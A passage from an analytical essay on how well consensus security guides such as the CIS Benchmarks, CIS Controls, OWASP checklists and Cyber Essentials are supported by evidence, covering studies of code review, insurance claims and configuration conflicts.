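- The **CIS Controls** field links the rule to the relevant safeguards in the CIS Controls.
- The **additional information** field holds anything else.

The nine rules after Rule 1.7.1 cover how to configure GDM, such as when the screen locks and whether it lists the users' names. They are for people who did not follow Rule 1.7.1, presumably for good reason. A Benchmark therefore makes more sense as a set of conditional instructions than as a checklist to complete in full.

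CIS separates Level 1 rules from Level 2 rules mainly by how much they may disrupt the system. For example, two neighbouring Debian rules cover AppArmor, which confines each program to the files and functions it needs. AppArmor can either block a program that oversteps its limits ("enforce" mode) or only log the violation ("complain" mode). The Level 1 rule accepts either mode, while the Level 2 rule requires enforce mode, which gives more protection but will also break more programs.

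A CIS Benchmark rule can be in Level 1 because it is harmless, even if it does little good, and a rule with excellent evidence can be in Level 2 because it slows the machine down. Level 1 therefore doesn't mean that the evidence is stronger. Medical panels using GRADE also consider burdens when they choose between a strong and a conditional recommendation, but they state their certainty about the benefit separately.

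None of the twelve fields is for the quality of the evidence. A drafter could cite a study under the references, but would have nowhere to record how good it was or that nobody had found one. As a result, very different rules can look alike. One Debian rule turns on address space layout randomisation, which loads programs at unpredictable places in memory so that attackers can't easily target them. The next group has six rules on the warning banners that people see when they log in. A banner may help in court, but it probably deters few attackers. Both kinds of rule have the same fields and the same "Automated" label.

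The evidence field could be short. For many rules, it could record that the protection follows from how the machine works. For example, telnet sends passwords unencrypted, so if it isn't installed, nobody can leak a password by using it. Other rules could carry a note such as "expert judgment, no studies found". CIS would seem somewhat less authoritative, but administrators would know which rules they could most safely drop when a business needs an exception.

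The impact field is also ambiguous. *Security Via Consensus* (LaVada, 2024), written by a CIS product manager, describes it as the security benefits of following the rule, but the Windows password rule uses it for drawbacks. Since the rationale already covers the benefits, anyone copying the template should call this field "drawbacks". Otherwise, drafters who misunderstand it will leave out the only part of the rule that gives reasons against following it.

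In the first three chapters of the Debian Benchmark, on initial setup, services and the network, 119 of the 125 rules are automated. One of the six manual rules is to install updates and patches. A scanner cannot determine by itself whether this rule has been met, yet the rule may matter more than most of the others. In a press release on Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches, CIS (2026) reports that exploiting vulnerabilities has become the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches.

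### How the CIS Controls set priorities

The CIS Controls have no single product to test against, so their drafters need another way to decide what to include. For version 8, CIS adopted five design principles. Drafters should choose controls based on what attackers do, and focus on the most critical measures rather than adding everything that would be good to do. Each safeguard should be practical and measurable, and the whole should fit alongside other frameworks. These principles work well for a short document, but only the first two concern how much protection a measure gives.

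The Controls used to be in order of priority, with the first six known as "cyber hygiene". CIS (2025) admits that this was too simple. Small organisations got stuck on the early measures and never reached later ones, such as the backups that would have let them recover from ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Since version 7.1, CIS has sorted the safeguards into three Implementation Groups, and each organisation decides which group it belongs to.

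| Group | Safeguards | Typical organisation | What the added safeguards are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG1 | 56 | Small or medium-sized, with little security expertise; mainly needs to stay in business | General attacks that do not single out a victim |
| IG2 | 74 more, 130 in all | Has staff who manage and protect its computers; holds sensitive client data | Coping with more complex operations |
| IG3 | 23 more, 153 in all | Employs security specialists; holds regulated data; an attack could seriously harm the public | Targeted attacks by skilled attackers, including through flaws nobody has yet fixed |

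The groups solve the backup problem because a small firm now gets a selection from across the Controls. But CIS makes two different claims about IG1. It says its community sorted the safeguards by difficulty and cost, and that IG1 contains the easiest and cheapest. It also calls IG1 "essential cyber hygiene", which every organisation should do first. Some measures are both cheap and essential, such as changing default passwords, but sorting by cost cannot show that the cheap measures are also the valuable ones.

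The groups also give a small firm 56 safeguards to implement but don't rank them. CIS evidently sees this as a problem. In June 2026, it awarded the University of Georgia $250,000 to build an open-source tool that will rank the safeguards for a given organisation by threat and cost (CIS, 2026). Although CIS has always promoted its list as a guide to what comes first, Tony Sager, a senior vice president there, said that organisations often know where their gaps are but not what to do next.

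### Groš's case against the Controls

If cost alone cannot justify the priorities, readers need some other reason to believe that the Controls work. Groš looked for one in 2019 and found only three facts about how the drafters had chosen the Controls: many organisations took part, they discussed the choice at length, and a public consultation drew more than 50 comments. He could not find out how the drafters had combined these opinions into one list.

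The promoters of the Controls instead stressed who had taken part, including British intelligence bodies and a senior figure from the US Defense Department. Groš calls this an appeal to authority and argues that a serious technology should be judged on how it was made. He is right that a list of eminent names cannot replace a record of decisions, but he goes a little too far. A reader who cannot test 171 measures, the number at the time, has some reason to prefer a list by people who defend large networks for a living. The names would be stronger evidence if the drafters had also published what each of them argued.

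Groš's best criticisms concern the claims of success. The promoters said that the US State Department had compared the Controls with the 3,085 attacks it suffered in the 2009 financial year and found "remarkable alignment". Groš asks what kinds of attack these were, how serious they were, and how alignment was measured, and finds no published data to answer these questions. He could hardly trace another claim, that a US national laboratory had produced a very favourable analysis for the electricity industry.

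The most widely copied claim was that the State Department had cut "vulnerability-based risk" by more than 88% across 85,000 systems. Nobody had defined the term. Groš guesses that it meant risk calculated from known vulnerabilities, and if so, the department could have achieved the reduction just by patching faster. Faster patching would be an improvement, but it wouldn't show that fewer attacks succeeded.

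Groš also explains why nobody had checked whether the Controls work. CIS would suffer if they turned out to be no better than the alternatives, and so would SANS, which sells expensive courses on them. Vendors will sell whatever customers believe in. Users do not like to find that their effort was wasted, and following the same list as everybody else gives them some protection from blame after a breach. These incentives do not show that the Controls fail, but they do make the silence of the people best placed to know poor evidence that the Controls succeed. Groš concludes that scientists with no stake in the Controls should test them.

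### The Community Defense Model

In July 2020, the year after Groš's paper, CIS (2020) published the Community Defense Model, which it described as a way to bring more rigour and transparency to the Controls. The model uses ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. It lists tactics, which are roughly the steps of an attack, and techniques, which are the ways of carrying out each step.

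CIS builds the model in four steps:

1. It picks the five most important types of attack, using Verizon's annual study of breaches and, since version 2.0, other threat reports as well.
2. It writes an "attack pattern" for each type, which is a list of the ATT&CK techniques involved.
3. It works out which techniques each safeguard can hinder or detect.
4. It calculates what share of the techniques in each pattern the safeguards cover.

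The current results are from version 2.0, released in September 2021. CIS gives the totals, and CIS (2021) adds figures for each type of attack. CIS's two announcements give the figure for all 153 safeguards only in some cases.

| Techniques in | Covered by IG1 | Covered by all safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| All five attack types together | 77% | 91% |
| Malware | 77% | – |
| Ransomware | 78% | 92% |
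| Web application hacking | 86% | – |
| Insider privilege and misuse | 86% | – |
| Targeted intrusions | 83% | – |
| The whole ATT&CK catalogue | 74% | 86% |

The results support CIS's advice to start with IG1, the cheapest group, provided that covering a technique means roughly the same thing for each safeguard. IG1 contains a little over a third of the safeguards but covers 77% of the techniques, and the other 97 safeguards add only 14 percentage points.

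That condition is doubtful. For version 2.0, CIS counted a technique if a safeguard could mitigate or detect it, although detecting an attack helps only if somebody reads the alert and acts on it. A technique is either covered or not, so a safeguard that makes a method slightly harder seems to count as much as one that makes it impossible. The mapping also changed a good deal between versions. In version 1.0, IG1 covered 100% of insider misuse techniques. In version 2.0, CIS mapped more finely and left out techniques that a safeguard could not really affect, and the figure fell to 86%. The list of safeguards and the ATT&CK catalogue also changed, so the stricter mapping may not account for the whole drop. CIS deserves credit for giving up a perfect score, but a figure that can move this far in a year is not very precise.

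The model may also favour broad safeguards. CIS found that Safeguard 4.1, "Establish and Maintain a Secure Configuration Process", was the most effective against all five types of attack, and took this as support for using its own Benchmarks. That may be right, but the safeguard covers every setting the process might correct, so it can be credited with countering a great many techniques at once, and a narrow safeguard that always works would score lower.

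### Why 75% coverage can stop everyone or no one

CIS describes its result as defending against 77% of techniques, which can be very different from stopping 77% of attacks. Suppose every attack has three steps and attackers have four methods for each, making twelve techniques in all. An attacker needs one method that works at each step, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible routes. Suppose also that three organisations choose different safeguards, and that each safeguard blocks its technique completely.

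| Step | Methods | Plan A blocks | Plan B blocks | Plan C blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gain control | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Do damage | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Techniques covered | 12 | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| Routes left open | 64 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Plans A and B both cover 75% of the techniques, but Plan A leaves one working method at each step, so a persistent attacker always gets through. Plan B stops every attacker, and so does Plan C, with less than half of Plan A's coverage.

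How well Plan A does depends on how the attackers behave. If they pick one method at random for each step and give up when it fails, Plan A stops more than 98% of them. That is a fair description of criminals who run the same script against thousands of companies, but not of a skilled team targeting one company. CIS designed IG1 for untargeted attacks, and coverage is probably a better guide to how well it stops those than to how well it stops the targeted intrusions in the same table.

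Real safeguards also fail sometimes. If each block fails one time in five and the attacker gets one try at each step, Plan C lets through 20% of attacks and Plan B only 4%, because two blocks have to fail. A second complete barrier is therefore worth having. Plan A still lets through everyone who finds the open route.

CIS's descriptions do not settle which plan its safeguards resemble. Help Net Security's *Cyber-attack defense* defines an attack pattern in version 2.0 as the techniques required to carry out an attack. If every technique were required, blocking any one of them would be enough, and 77% coverage would be far more than anyone needed. But CIS describes ATT&CK as listing the many techniques that an attacker *could* use at each step, which makes most of them alternatives. We therefore need to know whether the safeguards block every alternative in at least one step, which a single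 percentage for the whole attack cannot show.

CIS seems to be moving in this direction. In a June 2026 webinar, *Evolving Cyber Defenses*, it announced a version 3.0 for later in the year that will consider when in an attack a safeguard stops the attacker, as well as whether it does. A table showing coverage at each step of an attack would be a large improvement. CIS could also weight techniques by how often attackers use them, since a rare technique currently seems to count as much as a common one.

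### Which of Groš's objections the model answers

The model deals best with Groš's complaint about vague language. The drafters had promised to give priority only to controls that stop a "known attack", and Groš objected that an attack on one organisation may look nothing like an attack on another. He suggested they probably meant the techniques attackers use, which change more slowly. CIS now uses this vocabulary. In effect, it has repeated the State Department's comparison of the Controls with real attacks, this time with defined terms and a stated method. A critic who thinks a safeguard does little against a given technique can now dispute a specific claim.

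CIS has only partly answered his complaint about the missing record. It built the model after choosing the Controls, so the model can test the list but not show how the drafters chose it or what they rejected. The Implementation Groups also existed before CIS first applied the model, and CIS describes the results as affirming its priorities. The results support those priorities less than they seem to, because many other selections of 56 sensible measures might also cover about three quarters of the techniques. CIS could check this by scoring rival lists, or random selections from its own 153 safeguards, the same way.

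The model does not make the assessment of the Controls independent. CIS states that the experts who help it write the Controls also help it apply the model, so the people who write the safeguards also judge what each one can do. A smaller concern is that, although the threat data comes from outside, mostly from Verizon, the people in this field know one another well. Philippe Langlois, the lead engineer and a co-author of Verizon's study, used to run data projects at CIS, including on the Controls, and helped to present version 3.0.

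CIS still makes some claims of the kind Groš disliked. In the press release on Verizon's 2026 study, Curtis Dukes, the CIS executive in charge of the Controls, said that the findings once again validated the importance of "prioritized, evidence-based safeguards". Figures on how attackers get in can show where defences are needed, but not that a particular defence works. The same release also reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of critical vulnerabilities in 2025. This is more awkward for CIS, because the model assumes that an organisation has put a safeguard in place, which many evidently struggle to do.

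Groš most wanted published accounts of organisations adopting the Controls, including which measures they took, in what order, how well they carried them out, and whether anyone broke in afterwards. Other researchers could then compare the cases. Mapping one catalogue to another can't provide this evidence, because the mapping contains no data on organisations or breaches.

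## How to test whether a guide works

Researchers have collected some of the outcome data that Groš wanted, though rarely about one named guide. They have had to test separately whether a guide helps the person using it, whether organisations that follow it suffer fewer incidents, and what it breaks, because a guide can succeed in one way and fail in another. A checklist might help a developer find flaws while the company's break-ins come from other causes. Strict settings might keep attackers out but stop so many programs that administrators give up on them.

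### Whether a checklist helps a code reviewer

The most direct experiment on a consensus guide is about code review, in which a developer reads a colleague's changes before they go into the product. OWASP publishes a code review guide with a 78-item security checklist. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether such a checklist helps developers find flaws.

The researchers wrote a 160-line Java change that lets people register for a web service, and planted two flaws in it. When a database query failed, the program copied the whole query, including the user's email address and unencrypted password, into a log file. The program also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can now defeat quickly. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

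The 150 participants, mostly professional developers, did not know what the experiment was about. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group just reviewed the code. Another heard that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two got the same information plus a checklist, and the website warned them about any items they left unanswered.

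Neither checklist had all 78 items, because earlier research recommends keeping a checklist to one page. One had 22 questions, including two that pointed to the planted flaws and some that did not apply to the code. The other had seven, all relevant. A real team could not expect a checklist as good as the seven-item one, because the people who wrote it knew the planted flaws.

| Group | People | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
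|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked to look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Asked, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Asked, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The published table gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 out of 41 is 68%. The misprint makes the short checklist look only as good as no checklist, though it did slightly better on that flaw.

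One sentence asking reviewers to look for security flaws raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, which is about four and a half times as high. The 33 people who were not asked had two chances each to find a flaw and took 8 of 66, while the 41 who were only asked to look took 44 of 82. Braz and colleagues report that reviewers were "eight times more likely" to detect a vulnerability, but the eight is an odds ratio, and odds are successes divided by failures. The odds were 8 to 58 (0.14) in the first group and 44 to 38 (1.16) in the second, and 1.16 divided by 0.14 is a little over eight.

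The effect also fits other evidence. In an earlier study that Braz and colleagues describe, 40 computer science students had to write a program that stored passwords. None of the 20 whose instructions left out security stored the passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 explicitly told to do so managed at least some protection. Developers seem to know more about security than they use. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 practitioners for *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, only nine mentioned security when asked what they look for in a review, but 111 said they always consider it when asked about security specifically.

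Adding a checklist to the instruction brought no measurable benefit. Of the 76 people who had one, 32 thought it had helped. Some said it made them recheck the logging code. Others read it only after finishing the review or paid no attention to it. Several who missed the weak algorithm said they did not know MD5 was unsafe, and one had judged it a good choice. A reminder to check the algorithm does not help someone who checks it and wrongly concludes that it is safe. A guide could fix this by naming the algorithms to avoid, but it would need more frequent updates.

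The lack of a measurable effect doesn't show that the checklists had no effect. From the estimates that Braz and colleagues publish, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-item checklist's effect on finding the weak algorithm runs from about a third of the odds to three times the odds. The seven-item checklist's seven-point lead on this flaw amounts to three people. An experiment would need more than 600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real lead of that size. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 143 participants and had 150 overall, but the comparison between checklist and no checklist leaves out the first group and so uses only 117.

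Drop-out may also have skewed the results. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 did not finish, and the researchers removed 15 more who had hardly taken part. If a long checklist drove away impatient reviewers, those who stayed would be unusually careful, and the checklist would look better than it is. The final groups are similar in size, which suggests that this did not happen on a large scale. But people who finished an unpaid review in return for a five-dollar donation to charity are probably more conscientious than most, so they may need a checklist less.

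The experiment also cannot show what a checklist does on its own, because everyone who had one had also been told to look for security flaws. Handing someone a security checklist already prompts them to think about security, so it might produce most of the gain that came from telling them to look for flaws. An awareness list such as the OWASP Top 10 could be valuable for this reason alone, even if nobody remembers its ten entries.

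Older research on checklists in formal code inspections is mixed. In one study, students using a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, while several other studies found no difference. Braz and colleagues also cite a thesis that looked at real software through HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report flaws to companies. It found that outsiders were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability when the developers had not followed an OWASP checklist. Developers who follow checklists probably take more care in other ways too, so this figure likely overstates the checklist's effect.

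Later experiments have started to vary the guidance itself. In *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024), one group of programmers saw only the type of weakness and the faulty line, while another also saw a description and the root cause. A similar design would suit configuration benchmarks, whose drafters put a lot of work into explaining each rule without knowing whether the explanations help. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) tests written specifications on five AI models that write code, and checks all 500 outputs with a security scanner whose makers knew nothing of the specifications. An independent check like this is sensible in any test of a guide, because judging work by the guide's own rules mostly shows whether people followed them.

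### Whether organisations that follow the advice suffer fewer incidents

Helping reviewers find more flaws is useful, but companies buy security to avoid break-ins. The most useful summary of the evidence on break-ins is *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* by Woods and Seymour (2023). They found 18 studies, seven academic and eleven from industry, that compared the security measures at real organisations facing real attackers with some outcome that mattered to the organisation. The studies reported 128 results in total. Because they measured different things in different ways, Woods and Seymour did not average the results, but looked for security measures that came near the top in study after study.

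Attack surface, the number of places where an attacker could try to get in, such as open network ports and services that nobody uses, came first. Some of it comes with the size of the business. Among web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Hardening, which is what CIS Benchmarks are for, can cut the rest. The insurance broker Marsh compared its clients' answers about eleven security measures with their insurance claims. Firms that did not use "hardening techniques" were 5.58 times as likely to make a claim as firms that did. The next largest ratio, for controlling administrators' accounts, was 2.92.

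Patching speed came second. The insurer Coalition found that customers with even one unfixed critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim. Those running software its maker no longer updates were 3.69 times as likely to make one, the highest ratio in that study.

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. The results for it are harder to interpret. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. Google found that prompts on the user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted ones. Yet in Marsh's comparison of whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the smallest effect of the eleven measures, with a ratio of 1.44.

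Both results can be right. A company may protect most accounts but forget an old one, and an attacker needs only one unprotected account. Marsh's clients may also face more skilled attackers than the average email user, and firms that feel threatened may be the first to adopt the measure. Woods and Seymour put most weight on uneven roll-out, and conclude more generally that how an organisation implements a measure matters more than whether it does.

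That conclusion is plausible, but I would treat it with some caution. Patching speed, one of their two strongest predictors, measures how well a firm does something over months. However, the largest number in the review, Marsh's 5.58, came from a broad question about whether firms used hardening at all. Patching speed may also predict well partly because it is a sign of a competent IT department, which prevents incidents in many other ways.

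The review includes an example of this kind of confounding. Among organisations hit by ransomware, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't restore locked files, so the organisations that had adopted it were probably better run and therefore also had working backups. Good management could inflate the apparent benefit of almost any measure in these studies, none of which was a randomised trial.

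The insurance industry also produced most of the evidence. Insurers and brokers have claims data that academics rarely see, and a financial reason to find out what predicts a claim. But they don't submit their reports to peer review and often leave out details of their methods. Woods and Seymour find it reassuring that these reports mostly favour maintenance, which is hard to sell, over products. That is a fair argument against commercial bias, but the top-ranked measures are also partly the ones that are easiest to see. Insurers often scan customers' networks from outside, so they can measure open ports and outdated software but not, for example, how carefully staff handle data. Woods and Seymour acknowledge this, and add that attackers see the same things.

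The review gives good support for hardening in general, but it cannot show which of the several hundred rules in a CIS Benchmark account for the benefit. Woods and Seymour suggest that a public body could track the settings associated with break-ins, as existing catalogues track vulnerabilities, and rank them by risk. This seems to me the most useful proposal in the paper, because the people drafting a benchmark could then cite evidence beyond their own agreement.

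Some people select measures by counting how many respected sources recommend them. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* explains how CACR, a cybersecurity research centre at Indiana University, used this method to cut the CIS safeguards to twelve for assessing local governments. CACR chose three sources with published methods (the Community Defense Model, a Microsoft report and the Australian government's Essential Eight) and gave each safeguard a point for every source that included it. The resulting list includes changing default accounts and three separate uses of multi-factor authentication, but omits patching ordinary software, which came second in the review of real incidents. The method is transparent and quick, but a safeguard can score well because three groups of experts share an opinion.

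### Cyber Essentials and its 92%

The evidence so far mostly concerns single measures. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014 and overseen by the department DSIT, allows a test of a whole package. It covers five technical areas, including firewalls, software updates and access control, and some government contracts require it. An organisation can assess itself and have the answers verified, or pay for the "Plus" level, which adds independent testing of its systems. Certificates last a year.

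The most favorable early result came from a study of four invented firms with realistic networks. Woods and Seymour report that Such and colleagues (2019) drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of about ten thousand and found that 137 could affect at least one of the firms. The scheme's controls fully or partly mitigated 135 of those 137 (98.5%).

This does not mean that the scheme stops 98.5% of attacks. The exercise assumed that firms install patches promptly, and many do not. It drew vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers exploit only about 5% of them and choose those that give them the most for the least effort. It counted partial and full mitigation together. It also started from a list of software flaws, most of which are fixed by patches, so a scheme that requires patching was bound to do well. Most breaches in the Verizon figures quoted earlier did not start with a software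 flaw. A criminal can log in with a stolen password, for example.

Outcome data have since appeared, and the headline figure is also very high. In a 2024 speech published as *cyber essentials 10 years on*, the minister for cybersecurity, Feryal Clark, said that certified organisations were 92% less likely than others to make an insurance claim, and concluded that the scheme was working. In early 2026 the UK government gave the same figure for "last year" and described it as "proving it works". The scheme's official overview repeats the figure alongside a claim that the scheme helps protect against almost all cyber threats.

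The 2026 release says that certified organisations made 92% fewer claims. Taken literally, this compares total claims and is unremarkable, because hardly any organisations are certified. The Record counted just over 31,000 certificates in February 2024, against more than five million eligible organisations. Clark's version is the one worth discussing because it compares claim rates.

An earlier figure had a better comparison group. According to CyberSmart's *key takeaways from the cyber essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in 2023 that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. CyberSmart is a vendor in this market and welcomes the figure, but comparing organisations with the same policy removes one source of error, since different policies cover different losses.

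Even so, both figures are suspiciously large. A 92% reduction means that uncertified organisations claimed more than twelve times as often, which is over twice the largest ratio Marsh found for any single measure. Five areas of protection may well reduce claims more than one does, but the firms that choose certification probably also differ in other ways that reduce claims, such as having someone whose job includes security. Many certifiers also include insurance with the certificate, often free, so some certified firms hold a policy they did not seek and might not think to use.

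The government published an independent evaluation alongside Clark's speech. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* dates the research to 2023. Much of what supporters quote from it is opinion. For example, 80% of those surveyed agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, but people who have paid for a certificate are not the best judges of that. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told The Record that some results were promising but that take-up remained very low.

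The low take-up does make a proper trial possible. The government could offer free certification to a random selection of small firms and compare their claims with those of the rest. If 1% of uncertified firms make a claim in a year and certification halves that, the trial would need about 4,700 firms in each group, and more if some firms decline the offer. This is still a small share of the five million firms. A cheaper first step would be to compare the two levels of the scheme. If the controls themselves prevent incidents, firms whose controls an outsider has tested should make fewer claims than similar firms that assessed themselves.

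A survey of Israeli firms that Woods and Seymour include provides weaker but independent evidence. Firms with six easy measures, including a strong password policy, up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication, reported attacks at about half the rate of others (42% compared with 80%). The firms self-reported both the measures and the attacks, and the same doubts about selection apply. Together with the insurance data, the survey makes it quite likely that basic packages help, but I don't think anybody knows by how much.

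### What following a guide breaks

Many organisations have a guide but do not follow it, and fear of breaking something is a common reason. Stöckle, Sammereier and colleagues (2023), at the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, found that computers in two southern German municipalities met only 12% and 35% of the rules in the guide meant for them. The administrators said they had many kinds of system, needed to keep them running, and did not want to interfere with them. Two municipalities are a small sample, but administrators at the researchers' own university told them the same.

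The fear of side effects is reasonable but usually exaggerated. In *Better Safe Than Sorry!*, Stöckle and colleagues report that Siemens applied a CIS guide of about 500 rules to a test system and had to leave out nine of them. But nobody knows in advance which rules will have to be left out. A standard installation of Windows 10 or Microsoft Office follows only about 18% of the corresponding CIS rules, so an administrator faces more than 400 changes. At a minute each, reading them and judging their side effects would take over six hours, so many people change only what they are sure of, or nothing.

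Stöckle and colleagues developed an automatic way to find the troublesome rules and tried it on the 507 rules of the CIS guide for Windows 10. They used a method from software testing to generate 305 combinations of rules in which every on-and-off pattern of any four rules appears at least once. Testing the rules one at a time would miss cases where two harmless rules cause trouble together, and testing every combination is impossible. The researchers applied each combination to a virtual computer, checked whether its programs still worked, and used a simple machine-learning method to identify the rules that explained the failures.

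The realistic test was a short script that creates a user account and then deletes it. It worked on a fresh machine and failed on a hardened one. It failed under 156 of the 305 combinations of rules, about half, which is what to expect when one rule is responsible and each rule is switched on about half the time. The cause was the fourteen-character minimum for passwords, because the script tried to set a password of six characters.

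The script worked again without that rule, but leaving the rule out is not obviously right. It would permit short passwords across the whole machine for one script that someone could edit in a minute. The choice is harder with old software that nobody can change. The method finds the conflict, but a person still has to decide whether to keep the rule or accommodate the software. At Siemens, administrators would also decide whether other protection should replace the missing rule.

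The search took twelve hours on two virtual machines. The researchers estimate that thirty rented machines could do it in two hours for about three dollars. In simulations with planted conflicts, the method found the correct answer 77% of the time, and almost always when six or fewer rules were involved. Its main weakness is that it depends on automatic tests of the software, which most organisations lack for their older systems. If the change breaks a program that no test covers, the organisation will find out only when users complain. Nobody has good data on how often rules conflict in practice or how many are typically involved.

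The impact field for the CIS password rule doesn't mention scripts. CIS could help collect reports from organisations on which rules they had to switch off after hardening their machines, and use each rule's impact field to show how often it caused trouble. An administrator could then start with the several hundred rules that almost never do.

### Why lists grow and seldom shrink

Most of these tests have checked whether a security measure helps. It is much harder to find evidence that a guide should drop one. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks this difficulty comes from the way security experts justify their advice. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the observation that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but nothing can show that a system is secure, because an attack may still come.

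If a guide claims that a password needs at least fourteen characters to be secure, no one can refute it, because a critic would have to show that some shorter password is secure, and there is no way to show that any password is. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but a defender of the rule can answer that he has been lucky so far. By contrast, correctly guessing one fourteen-character password would refute the claim that fourteen characters are enough.

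A new attack shows that existing measures are insufficient and gives a reason to add another, but no event gives a reason to remove one. If experts adopt a useless measure by mistake, they will never find out, so these mistakes accumulate. Nobody can rank the measures either, because each rests on its own untestable assumption.

Herley's main example is password advice. Using a different password for each account is enough to stop a break-in at one site from spreading to others, but requiring it of everybody leads to an absurd result. Someone with 100 accounts and reasonably strong random passwords would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. Herley also looked for evidence behind the usual advice on length, special characters and regular changes, and found no organisation that supported it with evidence of improved outcomes or a testable claim. OWASP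 called its recommendations "best practices", which he considers a way to avoid making any claim.

The claim that one security measure is better than another is testable if "better" means that people who follow the advice suffer less harm. But when a study finds no difference, the measure's supporters can usually explain it away. They can say that the measure helps only in circumstances that did not arise, as lifeboats help only if the ship sinks. They can also say that attackers may have used an easier route for now, or that the attack may be so rare that the study would have needed millions of people. Herley had therefore anticipated the objection that security comes in degrees, and that nobody sensible claims a twelve-character password is insecure, only that fourteen characters are better. A reader raised it in the comments on *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a post about Herley's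 paper by the security writer Schneier (2016).

These explanations are sometimes correct, so they can't simply be dismissed. Herley proposes that whoever recommends a measure state the conditions under which it should make a visible difference. For example, "multi-factor authentication improves security" is hard to refute. A testable version is that, among accounts whose passwords criminals have stolen, those with multi-factor authentication will be taken over less often. The Google and Microsoft studies came close to testing this. A guide could add a similar prediction to each rule with little effort, and drafters who could not write one would have reason to question the rule.

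*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes improving security claims through counterexamples, as scientific theories improve when an experiment contradicts them. I find this convincing for claims that a defence is sufficient, since every successful attack is a counterexample and shows what to repair. It helps less with Herley's problem, because the repair nearly always adds something to the defence.

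Lists do sometimes lose entries, though. The CIS Controls have lost 18 measures since Groš wrote, some of them perhaps through merging. OWASP dropped cross-site request forgery from the Top 10 once it had become rare. Neither change required anyone to prove that a measure was unnecessary. A list with ten places must lose an entry whenever it gains one, and its editors can use data on how common each flaw is to choose which. A maximum length is a crude solution, but it stops the accumulation that worries Herley.

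I think the better reply is that an editor can remove a measure without proving that it doesn't help. Every rule has drawbacks, such as help-desk calls and broken scripts, and these are much easier to observe than the attacks it prevents. If a rule causes a lot of trouble and nobody can find evidence that it helps, it is reasonable to drop it or make it optional, even though it might still do some good. Medical panels using GRADE routinely make this kind of judgment. Herley's argument therefore applies most strongly to guides whose drafters ask only whether a measure could help, since the answer is nearly always yes.

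Asking practitioners which measures work won't solve the problem. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021) surveyed 30 of them about the 20 CIS Controls of the time for *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*. Most respondents rated all 20 as effective or very effective. When asked to name up to three of the most effective, no more than seven people chose the same control, and no more than five agreed on any of the least effective. If a committee's members answered this way and it removed measures only by agreement, it would remove nothing.

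Experiments could be a better test. Braz and colleagues cut a 22-item checklist to seven items, and reviewers using the short list found about as many flaws as those using the full one. Their sample was too small to rule out a modest loss, and the short list was made to fit one piece of code. But a guide's editors could run a larger version across many kinds of code, giving some reviewers the full list and others a list with a few items removed at random. Items whose removal makes no difference would be candidates for deletion, and the editors could publish the reason.

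## How security guides come into use

Neither CIS nor OWASP can make anyone follow its guides, and an administrator can ignore them without either organization knowing. The pressure to follow them comes from software that already contains the rules, customers and insurers who ask about them, payment-card companies, and, increasingly, state laws.

### Software that contains the rules

Security guides take the least effort to use when they are built into tools. A scanner maker or cloud provider turns each rule into an automatic check once, and all its customers can run it without opening the guide. CIS encourages this by certifying other companies' products that configure computers to meet the Benchmarks or check whether they do. It also gives paying members "Build Kits" that apply the settings automatically on Windows, macOS and some Linux systems. This arrangement gives vendors rules that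 other people wrote and tested, and brings them into CIS as members.

An administrator still has to run the check, read the list of failures and change the settings. Terry Seiple, a security architect for the State of Minnesota, gives one reason to do this work in the Center for Internet Security's *CIS Benchmarks*. Minnesota applies the rules through group policy, the Windows mechanism for sending settings to many computers at once, which makes it "easy for us to give the auditor the data". CIS picked this testimonial, so it is weak evidence about customers in general. But the benefit Seiple mentions is less work with the auditor, which depends on somebody else having sent one.

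### Buyers, insurers and trainers

Buyers can use contracts to make suppliers follow a security guide. They can rarely inspect a supplier's systems in detail, so naming a public guide is an easy way to set a minimum. The British government, for example, requires Cyber Essentials for some contracts. OWASP's ASVS suits this purpose better than the Top 10 because buyers can cite its numbered requirements in a contract and testers can check them.

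An insurer can ask applicants which security measures they have before it offers cover, as the broker Marsh did with its eleven measures. Applicants then adopt the measures to get the policy or a better price. The weakness is that the insurer relies on applicants' own answers. Woods and Seymour, in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, describe a choice between an outside scan, which gives good data on part of a network, and a questionnaire, which gives poor data on all of it.

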